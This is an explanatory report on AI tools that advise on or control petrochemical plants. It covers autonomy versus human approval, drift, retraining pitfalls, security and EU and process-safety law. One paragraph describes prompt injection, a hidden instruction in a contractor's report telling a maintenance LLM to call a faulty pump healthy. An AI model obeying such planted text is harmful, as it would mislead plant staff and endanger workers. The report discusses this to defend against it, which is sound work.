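Borouge and Honeywell plan to let AI control plant operations rather than only advise on them. *Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE* (2025) announced a trial that would lead to the petrochemical industry's first AI-driven control room. In January 2026, Borouge said it had completed this trial in live production at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reports that the technology could raise efficiency by up to 20%, cut downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%. These are the companies' own estimates, and the report does not explain how they calculated them.

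In June, Honeywell (2026) introduced the product, Experion Cognition, whose AI agents act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. Neither 2026 announcement says which actions need a person's approval, how many upsets the agents handled during the trial or how often they were wrong. Borouge plans more demonstrations before deciding how widely to use the technology.

Honeywell has been more cautious with a similar product for buildings. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* that the software has an autonomous mode, but Honeywell's technology chief has kept it switched off and expects people to make the decisions for perhaps two to three more years. Emerson, which sells an advisory product, argues that taking control away from operators adds unnecessary risk, but it gives no data to support this.

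### Arguments for letting the tool act alone

Speed is a strong argument for letting the AI system act without a human check when a fault develops too fast for a person to handle and varies too much for a fixed rule. The failed reflux pump is too fast for a person, but a fixed rule can handle it, so a plant owner should find out how many of the plant's faults meet both conditions.

Another argument is that experienced operators are retiring. Honeywell says its agents will help less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. Correct advice may well help beginners most, but the medical experiments suggest that beginners are also more likely to accept wrong advice. If they couldn't have found the fault themselves, they may not be able to check the diagnosis. Honeywell also expects its product to widen each operator's responsibilities, which would leave less time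 to check each unit.

The simulation results are the most direct evidence for autonomy. In Alhazmi's main test, the LLM prevented every trip with no human involved, but a fixed rule table also prevented every trip in the dangerous episodes. The LLMs also often intervened needlessly, and nobody tested human operators on the same cases. These results justify further trials, but they don't show that removing the operator would make a plant safer.

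Alhazmi also points out that driverless trains can run unattended because they can stop safely if something goes wrong. A chemical plant can shut down too, but it loses production and restarting it is hazardous. A tool that can keep the plant running is therefore more valuable. An unnecessary shutdown by the tool also does more harm than an unnecessary stop by a train.

### Arguments for keeping the operator

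Operators may cope better than the tool with faults that nobody has modelled. Alhazmi accepts that operators' familiarity with a plant matters most when the plant behaves differently from the simulation. An operator might know, for example, that a certain valve sticks in cold weather. But people also struggle with unfamiliar faults, as the operators at Toledo did when naphtha reached a drum that normally held gas. A fair test would give operators and the tool the same unfamiliar faults in a simulator, with the same readings and time limit.

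Accountability is another reason to keep a person involved. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the person responsible for a decision that could kill someone must be able to justify it with facts about the case, not just by saying that the system is usually right. They consider an error worse if a person deferred to the system despite contrary evidence than if the organisation had openly let the system act alone. This supports making the human check effective, because an operator who sees only a summary and has ten seconds to approve the recommendation takes the blame without having had any real control.

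Operators can lose skill with both autonomous and advisory tools. Automation already leaves them with the rare abnormal cases, and a tool that takes over most of those gives them even less practice. If a crew diagnoses one serious fault a month and a new tool takes over nine out of ten, the crew would practise on a real fault only once every ten months, probably on one too difficult for the tool.

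Digital Watch's *NSA warns AI poses new risks for operational technology* reports that government guidance on industrial AI also warns of this loss of skill. The best experimental evidence in process control comes from AutoCAMS, where participants who had used the most automated aid struggled when they returned to managing faults by hand. Jovchevski and colleagues add that people who practise less may lose confidence in their own judgement, which would make them less willing to contradict the system.

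Having an operator only approve recommendations doesn't solve this problem, because approving them gives no practice in diagnosis. The owner should schedule simulator sessions in which crews diagnose faults with the tool switched off, and record their accuracy and speed. If the results get worse from one session to the next, the crew is no longer a reliable backup.

### When a human approver makes things worse

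An approver can add safety, but can also reduce it by refusing good advice or delaying it until it is useless. The table shows what happens to 100 recommendations under three sets of invented figures.

| Tool's accuracy | Operator's errors | Wrong actions stopped | Right actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Misses 60% of wrong advice, refuses 5% of right advice | 4 | 4.5 |
| 90% | Misses 20%, refuses 2% | 8 | 1.8 |
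| 98% | Misses 20%, refuses 2% | 1.6 | 2.0 |

If wrong actions and mistaken refusals do equal harm, the operator improves safety only in the second case. In the third, the operator is just as careful, but the tool makes so few errors that the operator refuses more right actions than wrong ones. If a wrong action does ten times as much harm as a mistaken refusal, the operator is worth having in all three cases, provided the check doesn't take too long.

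In Vyas and Mercangöz's study, when GPT-5 nano could act repeatedly, the LLM reviewing its actions accepted some that led to trips and rejected others that could have saved the plant. A human reviewer would have different weaknesses, but human approval has also failed in practice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the Patriot missile crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three people. The crews followed the system's automatic classification of the aircraft despite seeing that some displays were wrong.

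A plant owner should therefore decide separately for each kind of action whether the system can act without approval. Before removing approval for small feed cuts, for example, the owner can review a year of operators' refusals and check how many were right. If most were wrong and the cuts were easy to reverse, the approval step was probably doing more harm than good. Approval should stay for draining a drum of unidentified liquid, even if operators almost never find an error, because a single mistake could kill someone.

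## Keeping the tool reliable, secure and lawful in service

A tool that has passed every test can still become unreliable, because the plant it monitors keeps changing. Technicians clean equipment and replace sensors, and the supplier updates the software. The plant owner has to notice when such a change has made the tool worse, keep intruders out, and comply with the law.

### How drift misleads a detector

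Drift is a change in the plant or its sensors that makes a model's representation of normal behaviour out of date. It can make healthy equipment look faulty or faulty equipment look healthy. Both can happen with a heat exchanger that cools hot oil by passing it through tubes surrounded by water. Deposits slowly coat the tubes, so less heat gets through.

In this invented example, the oil leaves a clean exchanger at 60°C, and deposits raise that temperature by 1°C a month. Readings scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. Engineers train a detector on the six months before the yearly cleaning, when the temperature rises from 66°C to 72°C. These readings have an average of 69°C and a standard deviation of 1.8°C, so limits three standard deviations above and below the average are 63.6°C and 74.4°C. Technicians then clean the exchanger, and the oil leaves at 60°C again, five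 standard deviations below the average. The detector will raise false alarms for more than three months, until new deposits bring the temperature back above 63.6°C.

The engineers might then set the software to retrain every month on the latest six months of data, which creates a worse problem. If nobody cleans the exchanger, the temperature reaches 72°C after a year, and the new upper limit is 74.4°C. After 18 months the temperature is 78°C and the limit is 80.4°C. The limit stays above the temperature, so the detector treats the fault as normal. A detector trained once, on the first six months after a cleaning, would have kept its upper limit at 68.4°C and raised an alarm in the ninth month.

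The owner can avoid both errors by recording in the software when technicians cleaned the exchanger and by keeping a fixed reference for the clean state. A physical model is a good reference because it can calculate how much heat a clean exchanger should transfer at the current flows. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises owners to keep updating their models with new plant data, but this is safe only if somebody first checks that the data come from healthy equipment.

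### Why successful repairs mislead the next model

A tool that works well also spoils the records that would be used to train its successor. Suppose 100 pump bearings become damaged in a year. The tool flags the 80 that produce a clear vibration peak, and technicians replace them in time. The other 20 produce no clear peak, and their pumps fail.

The supplier then trains a new model to predict failures from that year's records. None of the 80 pumps with a peak failed, while 20 pumps without one did, so the new model learns to associate a peak with safety. The same records also distort the tool's score if the owner counts an alert as false whenever no failure follows, because all 80 correct alerts are then counted as false alarms.

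The best remedy is to label each case by what technicians found when they opened the machine, rather than by whether it failed. Records from before the tool was introduced are also valuable, because its warnings had not yet influenced repairs.

Statistical methods can treat a repair as the end of observation, recording only that the pump lasted at least that long. But the usual methods assume that the timing of a repair is unrelated to the risk of failure. Here technicians repaired the pumps because failure was likely, so these methods would still underestimate that risk. For cheap machines with a standby and no role in safety, the owner could keep a few flagged ones running under close watch to see whether they fail.

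### Monitoring the tool and its updates

A change in the number of alerts is the quickest sign of drift. In the earlier example of 2,000 machines, the tool gave about 42 alerts a week. If the alerts are independent, chance alone would keep nearly every weekly count between 23 and 61. A higher count suggests something has changed in the plant or the sensors. A lower count may mean a data connection has failed or the model has learned to treat faults as normal. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests a similar statistical check on a maintenance tool's predictions, with the results shown on the displays that operators already use.

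A problem takes much longer to show up in missed faults. With two faults a week and a 5% miss rate, the owner would expect 1.3 missed faults in 13 weeks. At a 20% miss rate, the owner would expect 5.2, so even a fourfold increase could take about three months to notice.

The owner should replay a library of known faults after every update instead of waiting for new ones. The library should also include harmless events that once caused false alarms, such as start-ups and the weeks after a cleaning. Comparing the old and new versions case by case is more useful than comparing totals, because a new version can catch two more minor faults while missing a dangerous one that the old version caught. An LLM may answer differently each time, so the owner should run each case several times. The supplier should not train on the library, or the replay will show only that the model has memorised it.

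Replay works only if the plant runs the same version that was tested. The owner should freeze the model, the prompt, the alarm thresholds and the document collection under one version number. A supplier can change an LLM that runs in its cloud even when the owner changes nothing, so the contract should require notice of every change and let the owner stay on the old version for a set time.

The owner also needs to keep the previous version of the tool ready to run, decide in advance what would trigger a return to it, and practise the switch. The previous version may not work if it relied on a sensor that technicians have since removed.

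Operators' refusals are another source of evidence if operators record their reasons. A short list of reasons is enough, such as "sensor known to be faulty", "repaired last week", "wrong cause" or "no time to check". If operators blame the same sensor for 12 of 20 refusals in a month, the owner should repair the sensor rather than change the model. Refusals shouldn't go straight into the training data as proof that the tool was wrong, because some will be operators' mistakes.

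### Treating a new model as a plant change

Chemical plants already have a procedure for changes that could have unexpected effects, and in the United States the process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires one. The rule covers processes with more than set amounts of listed chemicals and, with some exceptions, those with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid in one place (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*). A separate federal programme for preventing chemical accidents has almost the same requirement for a change procedure (text reproduced by J. J. Keller, 2024).

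The employer must have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. The procedures have to address five matters before any change:

| What the rule requires | What it could mean for a new version of a pump-fault model |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Why the supplier retrained it, and on which months of data |
| Effect on safety and health | Which known faults the new version misses that the old one caught |
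| Changes to operating procedures | What operators should do about a new kind of alert |
| Time period | A 30-day trial, with the old version ready to return |
| Authorisation | Approval by a named engineer at the plant, not only by the supplier |

The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before the changed process starts up. At the Toledo refinery, nobody had told the operators how a new level instrument changed the drum's behaviour.

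The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which means one that satisfies the design specification. A new pressure sensor of the same specification qualifies, but one with a different range doesn't. A retrained model is harder to classify because its specification may list its inputs and outputs but doesn't fix which readings will set off an alert. The management-of-change paragraph mentions neither software nor AI, so it is unclear whether an update to a purely advisory tool legally counts as a change.

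An owner should review every new model, prompt or sensor, because small edits can have large effects. In Alhazmi's test, adding one figure to the LLM's summary made it correct a problem it had ignored, but a different edit could do harm. The review can be short for a minor edit, as long as it includes replaying the known faults.

Other parts of the rule that affect these tools require employers to inspect and test sensors, alarms and interlocks, correct any that are outside acceptable limits, and update their hazard analysis at least every five years. If that analysis relies on an operator's response to an alarm, and the operator now waits for the tool's advice first, the analysis is out of date.

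### Falsified readings, hidden instructions and network paths

An intruder who can change the readings that reach the tool can hide a real fault or make the tool report one that doesn't exist. In the stuck-valve example, the clue was a flow of 40 tonnes an hour when the control loop had commanded about 70. An intruder could remove that clue by changing the flow reading to 70.

A detector that compares sensors can catch one altered reading, because that reading no longer fits the others, but it can't catch a whole set that an intruder has altered consistently. Evidence from outside the network is the best defence. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends training staff to check a tool's output with alternative sensors and with their own senses. False readings can also do lasting damage if the software later trains on them.

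LLMs are also vulnerable to prompt injection. A maintenance assistant receives its instructions as text, along with manuals, emails and past work orders, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions from the documents. A contractor's report could contain a hidden instruction to describe a pump as healthy. Searching only approved documents and limiting what the LLM can do both reduce this risk. If the LLM can only draft work orders, a hidden instruction could still lead to a bad draft, but it couldn't make the LLM open a valve.

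The tool's connection to the control system may be the largest new risk. The tool needs data from that system, and many suppliers run their software in the cloud. A permanent two-way link gives an intruder who breaks into the supplier a path into the plant. The Centre therefore prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out and the tool has no standing access to the control network. This suits a tool that only advises, but one that carries out changes once a person approves them needs a path back in, so giving it that authority leaves the plant more exposed to attack.

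Plant data can also leak. Flow and temperature readings reveal how a company makes its products, and if a supplier trains a model on them, the model may retain traces long after the plant has deleted the originals.

### What nine security agencies advise

The Centre wrote this guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and seven other agencies from North America, Europe and New Zealand, and they published it on 3 December 2025. It is voluntary. It consists of expert advice and reports no tests of how well the measures work.

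The agencies say LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants because they can invent plausible but false information. They also advise owners to limit how far AI controls equipment without a person involved, since a problem can grow before operators notice it. That advice would apply to an autonomous control room such as the one Borouge plans.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want the owner to keep an inventory of every AI component and everything that depends on it. The plant should log each component's inputs and outputs, and record the AI under its own identity. Otherwise an investigator may not be able to tell whether the software or a person changed a setpoint.

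As a failsafe, they want every process that uses AI to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control. Plants should add AI failures to their existing emergency plans, including how to bypass or replace the AI. For an advisory tool, the crew might need to know that the advice has stopped, which alarms still work and who will check the machines that the tool was monitoring. Operators who don't know that the advice has stopped could take the absence of warnings as a sign that the plant is healthy.

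The guidance also lists useful contract terms for buyers. Suppliers should explain which AI features a product contains and where the models run, and let the owner switch those features off. They should also tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice.

### When EU law treats a tool as a safety component

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, and a diagnostic tool can qualify as one in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product covered by EU safety law, such as pressure equipment, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Or it may be a safety component in the running of critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. That list might cover a gas supplier but does not include plastics plants.

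The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026) rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. Software used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

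The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the detection of worn parts as an example of a safety function if the failure of those parts could hurt somebody. They also count missed faults, false alarms, drift and late answers as malfunctions, though the resulting danger must be more than theoretical. The Commission published this draft in May, before the definition changed, but the new definition describes a safety function in almost the same words. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means (European Commission, 2026).

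The table applies these texts to some typical tools. The classifications are likely readings, not legal rulings.

| Tool | Likely to be a safety component? |
|---|---|
| Forecasts a pump's electricity use | No |
| Ranks routine repairs by cost | No, unless a wrong ranking could delay a safety-critical repair |
| Warns of a pressure dip that would interrupt production | Only if a missed warning could endanger somebody |
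| Adjusts a burner to save fuel | Yes, if a malfunction could cause a fire or explosion |
| Detects wear in a relief valve | Yes |

Purely advisory tools are most likely to avoid a high-risk classification when they deal only with cost, energy or output. Leaving the final decision to a person isn't enough. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not rule out a high-risk classification for infrastructure and the other sensitive uses that the Act lists. A plant-wide adviser may also avoid being classified as high-risk through the product route because it isn't part of any single regulated product.

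The supplier's description of the tool also matters, because the Commission takes the intended purpose from the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. Advertising a tool as a way to prevent explosions could therefore bring it within the definition. A company that buys a tool for saving energy and then starts using it as a safety monitor may take on the legal duties of the tool's provider. The owner should get the supplier's classification in writing and check it against how the plant uses the tool.

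### Human oversight, dates and machinery

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

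A separate article requires the company using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

An approve button alone would not meet these requirements. Warning operators about automation bias may not make their oversight effective either, since a warning alone did little for the students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment. Simulator exercises in which the tool gives wrong advice would be better evidence that operators can do what Article 14 requires.

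The Omnibus, which the law firm Cooley says entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of these duties:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI, for any AI system | Already applies |
| High-risk duties for safety components in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
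| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

A high-risk tool already on the market before its compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council do not mention retraining in their explanation of this exemption, so an owner who relies on the exemption should record what each update changed.

The Omnibus moved the EU Machinery Regulation, which covers many pumps and compressors, to a part of the AI Act's annex where most of the Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, expects manufacturers will in principle avoid a second assessment under the AI Act.

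The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, well before those additions are due. It already requires an outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A model that keeps learning in service fits that description better than one trained once and then frozen, which is another reason to freeze versions.

### Keeping the tool apart from the safety instrumented system

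IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires a plant to keep its safety system separate enough from the ordinary control system that faults in the control system can't compromise it. By the same reasoning, an AI tool may receive copies of the safety system's readings, preferably over a one-way link, but should have no means of changing a trip limit, bypassing a sensor or delaying a shutdown. If the tool crashes, the trips should work as before.

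The tool and the safety system can fail together, even if they run on separate software, when both depend on the same sensor. Suppose a plant loses cooling once every ten years, the operator and the tool together stop nine in ten of these events from reaching the trip point, and the safety system fails 1% of the time when it has to act. If these two layers of protection fail independently, the plant overheats dangerously once in 10,000 years. But suppose half of the safety system's failures come from a temperature sensor that the tool also relies on. When that sensor fails, the tool gives no warning either, and the interval falls to about 1,800 years.

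It is also safer for an owner to design the safety system as if the tool did not exist than to use the tool's earlier warnings to justify a weaker one. IEC 61511 lets a plant claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from its ordinary control system, and the case for claiming even that much from an AI adviser is weaker. The tool would have to catch at least 29 faults in a row to show a miss rate below 10%, and the operator would still have to respond correctly and in time.

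Standards for AI in safety functions are still developing. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to help design safety functions. Because it is a technical report, it describes methods and risks but sets no requirements that a supplier could certify against.

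The British standards body BSI says a new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will cover the same topics in more detail. The part containing worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. For a plant choosing a diagnostic tool now, the arrangement with the longest engineering record is the conventional one, in which a simple safety system protects the plant whatever the AI recommends.
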